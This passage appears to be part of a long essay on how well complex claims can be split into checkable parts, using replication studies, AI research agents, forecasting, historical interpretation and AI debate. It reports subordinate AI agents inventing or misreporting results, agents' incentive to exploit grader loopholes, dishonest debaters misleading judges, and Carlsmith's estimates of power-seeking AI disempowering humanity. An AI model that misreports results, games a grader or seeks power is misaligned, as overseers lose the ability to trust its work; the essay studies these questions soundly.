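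These results do not show that half of the original claims were false. The teams attempted to replicate only positive results, which tend to overstate effects, so some decline was to be expected. They also had to choose studies that were feasible to repeat. But other projects have found similar problems, including outside the social sciences. The New York Times (2026) describes an earlier project that matched the original results of only 39% of 100 psychology papers, and another that matched those of fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments.

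### A tree with thousands of leaves

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built very detailed trees for a related task. They asked AI agents to repeat the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. They worked with an author of each paper to write a rubric whose root claim is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. They split each requirement until an expert could check each part in less than 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 leaf claims across the 20 papers. Each leaf either passes or fails, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores.

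Because of this averaging, one mistaken grade makes little difference to the total. But the weights are matters of judgment, and Starace and colleagues accept that other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid. The total can also be high even when the most important experiment failed, if that experiment's weight is too low. Only 566 of the leaves, about 7%, test whether a result matches the paper. The rest cover whether the agent wrote the right code and whether it ran.

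Grading one attempt takes a human expert tens of hours, so a language model does it instead. The researchers tested the model on five attempts that people had already graded. Its overall F1 score was 0.83, where a perfect grader would score 1 and random guessing scored about 0.5. It did best at comparing results (0.94) and worst at judging whether code was correct (0.72). That is accurate enough to show roughly how well an agent did, but not to trust any particular grade on code. The researchers had not yet tested the model on submissions designed to fool it and could not rule out loopholes in the rubrics, and an agent trained to maximise its score would have an incentive to exploit both weaknesses.

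A cheaper version of the test grades only the code, without running it. OpenAI's model o1's scores on that version correlated only weakly (0.48) with its scores on the full test. So even if each piece of code looks right, that is limited evidence that the experiment will work.

The rubrics also took weeks to write, even with help from the original researchers, who knew what a good result looked like. Nobody has that knowledge yet when the question is new.

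### Sound engineering, poor research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's two papers as if for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

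The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduced every result. Subordinate agents invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught the mistake each time because it had been told to double-check. Local checks worked well here, and much of this work would probably have scored highly on a rubric like PaperBench's.

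The reviewers objected mainly to how the parts of a paper fitted together. One paper was about controlling a language model's style, for example by making it more formal or cheerful. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. This test is partly circular even if each step is carried out perfectly, because the training may only have taught the model those words. The agent also seemed to have picked the five main traits by hand, and the results did not extend to a larger set of ten.

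The other paper was about detecting when a model for tables of data becomes unreliable because the data have changed. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer agreed that the signals it had tried do not work, but called the conclusion "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The claims about the individual signals were true, but they did not justify a conclusion about all such signals.

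A careful judge could have spotted that leap by looking at a single inference, and AI reviewers did spot it. They raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Besides finding the faults, somebody had to recognize which ones made the paper worthless.

Checking the finished papers would also miss what the agents never tried. The agent that studied style had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five, without testing the alternatives it had listed. A reader could check every claim in its paper and not learn that a better approach was available.

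Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, but stronger models may do better. The argument that judgment matters does not depend on how often agents fail, because human researchers can also do every step competently and still produce a paper that isn't worth publishing.

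### Scientific claims on the five tests

Science does worse than formal proof on four of the five tests. A non-expert can check some leaf claims if the data are public, but many others require expertise or information that nobody collected. Local checking works to the extent that scientists can test their auxiliary assumptions separately. They often can, as with the loose cable, but a sound measurement can still be useless because of how the researchers obtained the data. Scientists seldom have an agreed combining rule, and experts who accept the same results may weigh them differently.

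A single finding may depend on one choice of control variable, but a claim supported by many independent methods can remain well supported despite several mistakes. So, unlike a long formal proof, it doesn't need a machine to check every step. However, it is hard to show that the methods are independent.

Coverage is as serious a problem for scientific claims as for the claim that a program does what its users need. A tree can leave out unpublished studies and analyses that nobody ran. Researchers could reduce both gaps by registering their plans in advance and reporting everything they did. A tree can also leave out an explanation that nobody has thought of, and those practices would not supply it. In 1859, for example, a complete list of the known explanations for Mercury's orbit would not have included general relativity.

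## How far does a forecast break down?

Forecasters have an agreed rule for combining their evidence, which scientists seldom have. Probability theory determines exactly how likely an event is, given the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. But those probabilities are themselves judgments, and usually nobody can check them.

### One forecast worked out in two ways

Suppose a town hopes to open a new swimming pool by the summer of 2028. The council must approve the plan, a national fund must award a grant, and the builders must finish on time. A forecaster gives approval an 80% chance. If the council approves, she gives the grant a 75% chance, and if both happen, she gives the builders a 50% chance of finishing on time. The chance that the pool opens is then 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 30%. The general rule, in which "|" means "given", is:

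> P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

She could also split the future into scenarios. A local election is due, and she thinks the party that wants the pool has a 60% chance of winning. If it wins, she gives the pool a 40% chance of opening on time, and if it loses, 15%. She multiplies the chance of each scenario by the pool's chance within it and adds the results: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 30%. The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility.

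If one calculation had given 30% and the other 45%, she would know that some of her numbers conflict, but not which ones. The agreement between the two calculations doesn't show that 30% is right, because she supplied all the numbers.

The chain also covers only one route to the pool, but a rich donor might pay if the fund refuses. If there is a 20% chance of this and the builders work at the same speed, this route adds 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5, or two percentage points.

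Each probability in a chain must be the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Six steps at 70% each give about 12%, but if the correct conditional values are 90%, the answer is about 53%. Later steps often become more likely because whatever helped the earlier ones is still present. A council that votes unanimously for a pool, for example, will probably also put a lot of effort into the grant application.

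Small errors affect a forecast less when it adds up scenarios than when it multiplies the probabilities of steps in a chain. If the scenario probabilities are right and the forecast within each scenario is off by at most five percentage points, the total is also off by at most five points, because it is a weighted average. In a chain, small errors in the same direction build up. Someone who gives 95% to each of six steps that are in fact certain ends up with 74% instead of 100%.

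### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump, the eventual nominee, a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive, including closer scrutiny by voters and a last attempt by party leaders to stop him, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 1.6%.

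Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the result alone doesn't show that Silver was wrong. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives better evidence. When Trump had passed the first four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put that chance at 74%.

Yudkowsky blames a general habit he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Forecasters judge a late step by what they believe today, instead of imagining how their beliefs would have changed if every earlier step had succeeded. They may also treat a step as necessary when it can be avoided, though he doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case. And because people tend to give each step a moderate probability, anyone can make an event look almost impossible by listing enough steps. He advises against this style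 of reasoning altogether.

Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* adds that the choice of six stages was arbitrary, and that success at one stage can also lower the chance of success at the next. Ignoring dependence can therefore make an estimate too high as well as too low. The article also reports Silver's explanation that he had acted like a pundit instead of using a statistical model.

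Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors could one day revive a frozen body. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he knew of no other route worth counting. He accepted that it is very hard to imagine having really seen several surprising things happen. But he still thought the method was good in general, and pointed out that businesses use it successfully to predict how many potential customers will buy.

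Kaufman is right that breaking a forecast into steps is not a fallacy. The chain rule is a theorem, so a wrong answer must come from bad conditional probabilities or missing routes. His business example shows that the method is safe when the conditional probabilities can be measured. There, a shop can count how many of the people who put something in their basket go on to pay for it. Silver had nothing similar to count, and readers couldn't tell from his 50% whether he had taken the earlier stages into account.

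People also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying the probabilities at all, which makes a long chain of steps look more likely to succeed than it is. Tim van Gelder, in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain this error. In ordinary life the steps are seldom independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would often give too low an answer.

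### Six premises about AI

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a chain of claims to estimate the risk that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) considers systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. Open Philanthropy then asked others to review his argument and give their own estimates. The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction.

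The table gives Carlsmith's original figures, those of two reviewers who disagreed strongly, and the superforecasters' medians. Each premise is conditional on the ones above it being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Daniel Kokotajlo | David Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
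| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Some of the systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | 5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| **Overall estimate given** | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

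Such a table helps locate a disagreement. Kokotajlo and Thorstad almost agree on whether people will be able to build the systems, but differ by a factor of 750 on how hard it will be to make them safe. They could now argue about only that point. But no judge could look up who is right, and the twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to more than 77%.

The last two rows differ for Kokotajlo and for the superforecasters. Some of the superforecasters' gap may come from the arithmetic, since multiplying six medians need not give the median of the forecasters' own totals. That can't explain Kokotajlo's gap, but he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and did not have to derive his overall estimate from the six premises. A catastrophe could also happen without all six being true, for instance if somebody built the systems out of curiosity without a strong incentive,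 so Carlsmith treats his product as a lower bound.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his numbers were unstable. His estimates ranged from about 1% to 40% as he varied the premises from low to high values, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his central estimate to more than 10%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, thought the 5% came largely from the structure of the argument. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he points out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2*ⁿ*, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. The 5% falls between those two figures. His own quick estimates for a three-premise version multiplied to 77%, while his estimates for the six premises multiplied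 to 69%, although both were for the same catastrophe.

Soares also reversed the argument, supposing that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously. Cautious-looking probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give only a 22.5% chance of survival. He did not endorse these numbers, but used them to show that whichever outcome is presented as needing a long chain of conditions tends to look unlikely.

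Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, so this chain left out routes too. Some predictions do require many things to happen, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He concluded that a good tree has as many separate steps as the argument really has, and that finding it takes "a kind of discriminating taste". We can use probability theory to combine the probabilities of the steps, but not to decide which steps belong in the tree.

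### What happens when people list the branches

Psychologists have measured how much the choice of branches affects people's estimates. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked what share of failures each reason accounted for. The full diagram listed the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine faults, vandalism, and "all other problems". People who saw it attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems".

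Another group saw a diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. People with the full diagram had given those three causes a total of 39%, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14%. They largely forgot about causes that the diagram did not show, and experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied the opposite manipulation in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. Unpacking the category this way brought the estimate closer to the truth, since about nine deaths in ten are natural. But unpacking also raised the estimate for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%,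 much further from the truth.

Tversky and Koehler explain this by supposing that people judge the strength of support, *s*, for each hypothesis, and that the judged probability of *A* against *B* is *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)). Naming the parts of *A* reminds people of ways it could happen, so its support goes up or stays the same, even though its meaning is unchanged.

A partisan can therefore make an event look less likely by listing the steps it needs, or more likely by listing the ways it could happen, without saying anything false. A judge can protect herself to some extent by asking for both lists, though she then has to decide what to do if they imply different probabilities.

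Breaking down an estimate sometimes improves it. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong (1994) had 280 people make 1,078 estimates for ten problems, some directly and some by multiplying simpler quantities. Decomposition improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure about, but it often made other estimates worse. In a 2001 review of the research, MacGregor recommended decomposition for very uncertain quantities, and caution when people know less about the parts than about the whole. He also warned that errors in the parts are especially harmful when they are correlated and the parts are multiplied. Most of this evidence is about quantities, so it applies only indirectly to the probabilities of events.

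### Checking whether the numbers fit together

A judge who can't check any single probability can still check whether several are compatible. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten such checks to language models. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies. Two others use the chain rule and the sum over scenarios.

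They measure an inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can bet against both and make money whoever wins. Small differences between answers are normal, so a model fails a check only if the guaranteed profit passes a threshold. They set the threshold at roughly the profit available when the two parties' chances add up to 110%.

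More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. For some checks, such as the one based on the chain rule, the correlation with accuracy was above 0.9, while other checks were poor guides to accuracy. Consistency can be measured without waiting for the outcome, which makes it useful for questions about the distant future. However, the models all date from 2024, and the correlation may only mean that better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to make them consistent, it improved on the checks they had chosen but not reliably on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate.

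A coherent forecast can also be completely wrong. A forecaster who is certain of every detail of an imaginary future passes all the coherence checks, because her probabilities of 0 and 1 are consistent with each other.

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute uses related trees to find questions worth asking. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), it interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who proposed 75 questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk from AI. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 under each possible answer. A question is informative if those estimates differ a lot and neither answer is almost certain. On average, the questions that would have answers by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

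A tree of this kind commits the forecaster in advance. If she puts the risk at 10% should some event happen by 2030 and at 2% otherwise, other people can hold her to the matching figure in 2030. But they will have learned only whether the event happened. Both figures will still be her opinions, and so will the measure of how informative the question was.

### Do AI forecasters benefit from smaller questions?

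Researchers usually grade forecasters with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used this score to test decomposition. AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about politics, business, court cases and similar subjects. For 500 of them, the researchers had a system split the question into three to five sub-questions and research those as well. Its score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, a difference they report as significant.

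The gain is encouraging, but it may not come from the tree. Bosse and colleagues describe the sub-questions as additional research effort, and spending the same effort on the original question might have worked equally well. The research on the sub-questions also took place two days later, so it could have drawn on newer information.

Asking a model to reason more formally can even make its forecasts worse. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on several models, and most made almost no difference. Reminding the models to consider how often similar events happen helped slightly, but encouraging them to use Bayesian reasoning, in which one updates probabilities step by step as evidence comes in, made their forecasts noticeably worse. Models have since improved, so the result may not apply to the latest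 ones.

### Why outcomes don't grade the steps

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecaster's answers, not of the steps behind them. If the council rejects the swimming pool, nobody can check the 75% chance given to the grant. If the pool opens on time, every step has succeeded, but that is consistent with almost any set of probabilities for the steps.

Grading forecasts takes many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of many independent events whose true probability is 60%. After ten events, her record will probably look fine. It takes about a hundred before the shortfall is clearly larger than chance would explain. Bosse and colleagues give this as the reason researchers need so many questions. Each question also needs exact wording. When an expert carefully checked 100 of their questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, he found three that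 nobody could settle.

A good average score can have several explanations. About 29% of Bosse and colleagues' questions had the answer yes, so someone who gave 29% to every question would have had a Brier score of about 0.21 without reading any of them. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares language models with the same kind of baseline on 3,000 prediction-market questions, because a low score alone doesn't show how much a model has learned from an individual question. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) finds that models trained in different ways can improve their Brier scores by similar amounts for different reasons. For instance, some became less biased, while others made better use of information.

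Carlsmith's premises are even harder to grade. They concern a single future, and he warned that their wording was too imprecise for a prediction market.

### Scoring probabilities in a debate

If two AI systems debate a forecast, the judge needs a way to reward honest probabilities. Barnes and Christiano found that declaring the debater with the better answer the winner doesn't work. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the other says 99.99%. In 98 cases out of 100, the claim turns out to be true, so the higher number looks better and the exaggerator wins.

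A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because debaters can expect their best score by stating the probability they really believe. Barnes and Christiano chose one based on the logarithm of the probability that a debater gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the exaggerator scores about 0.02 more than the honest debater each time the claim is true, but about 5.3 less when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the exaggerator can expect to finish about 8.6 points behind. This works only if training rewards the size of the score rather than wins.

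The rule also needs an answer to score against. For past events, developers can use what happened. In a debate about 2070, the only available answer is the judge's opinion, so the rule rewards debaters for predicting that opinion, whether or not it is well founded.

Barnes and Christiano found a further problem when the answers depend on each other, as they do in an obfuscated argument. Suppose the honest debater knows that one of her opponent's two claims, *A* and *B*, must be false. If she gives each a 50% chance of being true, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude that there is a 25% chance both are true, although the debater knows this is impossible.

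They solve this by making each answer conditional on the dishonest debater's earlier answers. The honest debater now gives *A* a 50% chance, and *B* a 0% chance if *A* is true. With four claims, exactly one of them false, she would answer 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%, which multiply to zero, as they should. She can now express what she knows. But the judge has more to keep in mind, because she must assess the fourth claim assuming the other three are true, even if at least one of them looks absurd to her.

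### Forecasts on the five tests

The strongest part of a forecast that has been split into separate claims is the rule for combining them. It is as exact as the rules of logic, and the parties can accept it before they know each other's numbers. The leaf claims, which are not split any further, are the weakest part. A judge can check how many similar pools opened late, and with enough such records, statistical formulas can produce good estimates. But for an unusual event, most leaf claims are opinions about what would happen if several other things happened first, and many of those conditions will never arise.

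Each calculation is easy to check locally, and so is a contradiction between two probabilities. The probabilities in a chain are much harder to check separately, because the judge has to assess each one as if all the earlier steps had succeeded. One slightly wrong step makes the answer only slightly wrong, unlike in a proof. A bias that affects every step, such as a preference for moderate numbers, is more dangerous, and the judge may share it.

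Coverage is also a serious weakness, because a forecast has to include the probability of routes that neither the forecaster nor an opponent has thought of. She can make her list formally complete by adding a branch for "everything else", but the experiment with the car suggests that she will give that branch far too little weight.

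## How far does a historical interpretation break down?

Unlike forecasters, historians know how events turned out. Everyone accepts that a great European war began in the summer of 1914, and most historians of its origins use the same documents, but they still disagree about who was responsible.

Historians make claims at three levels. They state single facts, for example that an ambassador sent a telegram on a certain date. They make causal claims, for example that a promise in the telegram led to an attack. And they interpret whole periods or events, for example by arguing that one country was mainly responsible for a war.

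### Who was responsible for the First World War?

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in a 1961 book, translated as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, that Germany's leaders bore a large share of the responsibility. Here is a simplified tree for the stronger claim that they bore most of it:

- Germany's leaders bore the main responsibility for the war.
  - They promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, even if this meant war with Russia.
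    - On 5 July 1914 the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in Berlin reported this promise by telegram. (Anyone who reads German can check the text)
    - The German chancellor confirmed it the next day. (Checkable in the same way)
  - They knew that war with Russia was a serious risk. (Partly checkable)
  - Austria-Hungary would not have attacked Serbia without the promise. (Checking stops here, because this never happened)
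  - Their decisions mattered more than those made in Vienna, St Petersburg, Belgrade, Paris and London. (Checking stops here, because there is no agreed way to weigh them)

An expert can also test whether a document is genuine, though the result isn't always conclusive. Some of the best evidence for what the chancellor feared in July 1914 comes from the diary of his adviser Kurt Riezler, and some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote those entries later.

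The claim about Austria-Hungary is harder to check. Its government sent an envoy to Berlin to ask for support before deciding what to do, which suggests that the answer mattered. It had also considered attacking Serbia in July 1913, and held back when Germany advised against it. But the heir to its throne had not yet been murdered in 1913, so the comparison is imperfect, and we can't observe what Austria-Hungary would have done in 1914 if Germany had refused.

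Historians can disagree about an interpretation without disputing any of the facts it rests on. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark accepts that Germany made the promise, but he gives much more attention to Serbia, Russia and France than Fischer does, and is more interested in how the war came about than in who was to blame. A judge who had confirmed every telegram would still have to choose between the two accounts.

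### Is an interpretation more than its sentences?

The American philosopher Louis Mink thought this difficulty was inherent in historical writing. A chronicle is a list of dated events joined only by "and". It is true if every entry is true, and anyone can combine two true chronicles into a longer one. In *Narrative Form as a Cognitive Instrument*, first published in 1978, Mink argued that a narrative also contains a claim about how its events belong together, and that this claim can't be broken down into the claims of its individual sentences. Fischer's and Clark's books therefore can't be combined into one longer history of the war, even if every sentence in both is true.

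Mink used the term "configurational comprehension" for the ability to see many events as parts of one pattern. According to *Historical Narrative as Performative Structuration*, he considered it a way of understanding distinct from those of science and philosophy. In a 1966 essay, he had already argued that historians' conclusions can seldom be detached from the accounts that lead to them. A chemist can use a published melting point without repeating the experiment, but someone who reads only the last page of a history of a war will hardly know what its conclusion means.

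The Dutch philosopher Frank Ankersmit argued in *Narrative Logic* (1983) that a term such as "the Renaissance" stands for a proposal to look at the past in a certain way, not for a thing that historians found there. Each statement in a historian's account describes something about the past, and all the statements together define the proposal. Ankersmit held that the proposal, unlike the statements, can't be true or false. It can only be more or less useful, for instance because it makes sense of more of the past than its rivals do.

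If Ankersmit is right, there is no combining rule, because the truth of the sentences doesn't determine the value of the interpretation. But his view also implies that changing any statement produces a different interpretation, which is hard to believe. If Clark had got the time of a telegram wrong by six minutes, correcting it would not change his interpretation of the war.

The philosopher Jouni-Matti Kuukkanen defends a more moderate position in *Postnarrativist Philosophy of Historiography* (2015). He treats a work of history as an argument for a thesis, which a reader can usually state in a few words. He agrees that such a thesis isn't true in the way a date is. But historians can still give better or worse reasons for it, and others can assess how much evidence it covers, how coherent it is, and how well it answers earlier historians. The interpretation can then be broken back down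 into something like a claim tree, though the last step is still a judgment about how good the reasons are overall.

Even on Kuukkanen's view, an account can mislead without containing a false sentence. A history of July 1914 could describe every German decision in detail and give Russia's mobilisation one line. Another could do the reverse and leave readers with the opposite impression. The starting point matters too. A book that opens with the archduke's murder in June 1914 draws attention to Serbia, while one that opens with the growth of the German navy draws attention to Germany. Historians can't avoid such choices, because they have to leave out almost all of the past.

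### Reasoning back from the evidence

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker thinks much historical work is closer to science. In *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), he describes historians as inferring the common causes of the surviving evidence. They find similarities between documents, ask whether these are more likely if the documents share a source than if they don't, and then work out what the source was.

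Suppose two people who attended the same meeting each wrote in a letter that the lights had failed. If the lights failed, each had perhaps a 1 in 10 chance of mentioning it, so the chance that both would is 1 in 100. If they didn't, each had perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of inventing this detail, so the chance that both would is 1 in a million. The letters are 10,000 times more likely if the lights failed than if they didn't. This holds only if the writers were independent. If one had read the other's letter, the agreement would show very little.

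Tucker's account explains why historians from very different backgrounds agree on so many facts. It works less well for responsibility, because the leaders' guilt left no traces beyond those of their decisions. Tucker accepts that the evidence is often too thin to decide between theories, and that historians then tend to divide into schools.

Lawyers can keep track of such inferences by drawing all the evidence in a trial as a chart, a method that the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published in 1913. Each piece of testimony, each physical fact and each conclusion gets a numbered symbol, and lines show what supports what. For example, one line might run from "a witness says that the accused threatened the victim" to "he did threaten him", and another from there to "he wanted to kill him". A defence claim that the threat was a joke goes beside the inference it weakens.

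The method can handle a lot of evidence. Joseph Kadane and David Schum used it in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Sacco and Vanzetti Evidence* (1996) to map 395 items from an American murder case of the 1920s. But a chart doesn't determine how strong each inference is, so Kadane and Schum had to supply the probabilities from their own judgment or other people's. Wigmore thought a chart could show people what they believed and how they had reached that belief, but not what they ought to believe.

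### A judge follows the footnotes

A libel trial in London in 2000 tested how much a judge who is not a historian can establish about works of history. David Irving, a British writer on Nazi Germany, sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin Books. In *Denying the Holocaust*, Lipstadt had accused him of distorting evidence to suit his politics. English law presumed the accusation false, so the defendants had to prove it substantially true. The judge sat without a jury and wrote a 335-page judgment, according to the encyclopedia article *Irving v. Lipstadt*.

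The judge, Charles Gray, had to decide whether David Irving had handled the evidence as a conscientious historian would and, if not, whether this was deliberate. He explained in *Trial Judgement* that it was not his task to decide what had happened in Nazi Germany. The defence relied on nineteen examples from Irving's work. Its experts, chiefly the Cambridge historian Richard Evans, had compared what Irving wrote with his sources.

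One example concerned Kristallnacht, the night in November 1938 when Nazis attacked Jews, synagogues and Jewish shops across Germany. David Irving had written that Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, telexed instructions to restore order and protect Jews and their property. The defence produced a telex that Heydrich sent at 1.20 a.m., telling the police not to obstruct the attacks except in a few cases, such as when a fire might spread to neighbouring buildings. Irving replied that he had been summarising a different message, the one in his footnote. The defence obtained that message overnight, and Irving accepted that it could not have been his source. He then called the passage an innocent error.

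Gray could settle what the telex meant by reading it and comparing it with a few lines in a book. In another footnote, David Irving cited sources for his claim that Jews had committed 31,000 frauds in a single year, mainly insurance swindles. Evans traced the footnote to remarks by Kurt Daluege, a committed Nazi, and reported that even the transcript of those remarks did not contain the figure. The defence said official statistics showed no more than 74 Jews convicted of insurance fraud. Irving answered that he had cited the wrong sources and could no longer get into the German archives to find the right ones. Gray was sympathetic about the archives but not persuaded that any such documents existed.

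Some omissions were just as easy to check. David Irving quoted the former foreign minister Joachim von Ribbentrop's belief that Hitler had not ordered the destruction of the Jews. He left out Ribbentrop's next comment, that Hitler at least knew about it. The quotation was accurate but misleading, as a reader could see from the next line of the source. An omission is much harder to find when the missing evidence is in another archive.

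Other questions could not be settled one document at a time. The two sides argued at length about whether certain German verbs meant removing people or killing them, and Gray found this of little help. Both sides agreed that the meaning depended on context, so Gray considered Hitler's earlier speeches, his policies and the mass shootings he had approved, and concluded that most of the disputed statements did refer to killing.

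David Irving attacked the evidence about Auschwitz item by item, and Gray accepted some of his points. Few of the surviving building records referred clearly to killing, some photographs were hard to interpret, and some witnesses had exaggerated. But the documents and the testimony supported each other, and there was no evidence that the witnesses had copied one another. Gray concluded that no fair-minded historian would seriously doubt that the Nazis had murdered hundreds of thousands of Jews in gas chambers there. His reasoning is a cumulative argument of the kind Tucker describes.

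David Irving used a similar argument himself when he said that the accounts of several of Hitler's adjutants, the officers who attended him, corroborated one another. They had said after the war that Hitler was angry when he heard about Kristallnacht. Evans pointed out that these men had reasons to excuse both Hitler and themselves, so a shared motive could explain why they agreed. Gray held that a historian should have rejected their accounts where they conflicted with documents written that night.

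### From errors to dishonesty

To win, the defendants also had to show that the errors were deliberate. Gray noted that historians make mistakes, but he found no case in which David Irving had misread the evidence to Hitler's disadvantage. If innocent errors are as likely to count against Hitler as for him, the chance that ten of them will all favour him is about 1 in 1,000. Gray didn't calculate this, but he similarly reasoned that genuine mistakes would not be so consistent.

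The pattern alone doesn't prove dishonesty, because a historian who sincerely admired Hitler might also make all his mistakes in Hitler's favour. So Gray relied on other evidence too. He found many of David Irving's explanations unconvincing. He also found that Irving applied a double standard to documents. Irving had, with little reason, dismissed an inconvenient letter about Auschwitz as a forgery, but had relied on a forged report of deaths in the Dresden bombing after an archivist warned him about it. Irving's speeches and political associations showed that he had a motive. Gray concluded that most of the falsification was deliberate, and found for Lipstadt and Penguin.

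This conclusion did not depend on every accusation being upheld. Gray rejected the complaint that David Irving had suppressed a story about a protest to Hitler, because the story was at least third-hand and Irving might not have known of it. Gray also saw nothing wrong with Irving's treatment of one of Hitler's speeches, since Irving had quoted the relevant part in full.

Gray could also find fault with an interpretation without deciding which one was right. David Irving relied heavily on an undated, unsigned note that he read as showing that Hitler wanted to postpone the entire "Jewish question" until after the war. Gray thought it at least as likely that the note concerned only people of partly Jewish descent. He did not have to choose between the two readings, because Irving had presented the note as incontrovertible evidence when there were strong reasons for doubt.

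But the same method would not show which of two honest interpretations is better. Two of the defence's experts, Christopher Browning and Peter Longerich, disagree about how the Nazi leadership decided to murder all of Europe's Jews. Browning places the crucial decisions in the autumn of 1941, while Longerich describes a gradual process that continued into 1942. Following their footnotes would confirm that both use real documents responsibly, but it would not settle the disagreement.

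The trial also shows how much work a simple check can require. Gray could compare a sentence with a telex because somebody else had already found the right ones. The experts' reports came to more than 2,000 pages, and one of Evans's assistants had to search a file in Munich for evidence that turned out not to be there.

### When every claim is true

Debate researchers found that true claims can mislead in physics too. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments from 2019 in which dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way, so that each of their claims could be true and the judge could still reach the wrong answer. An honest debater who could only attack this argument seemed to be at a disadvantage, so the researchers had both debaters present their own case at the same time and allowed objections to an argument's structure as well as its claims.

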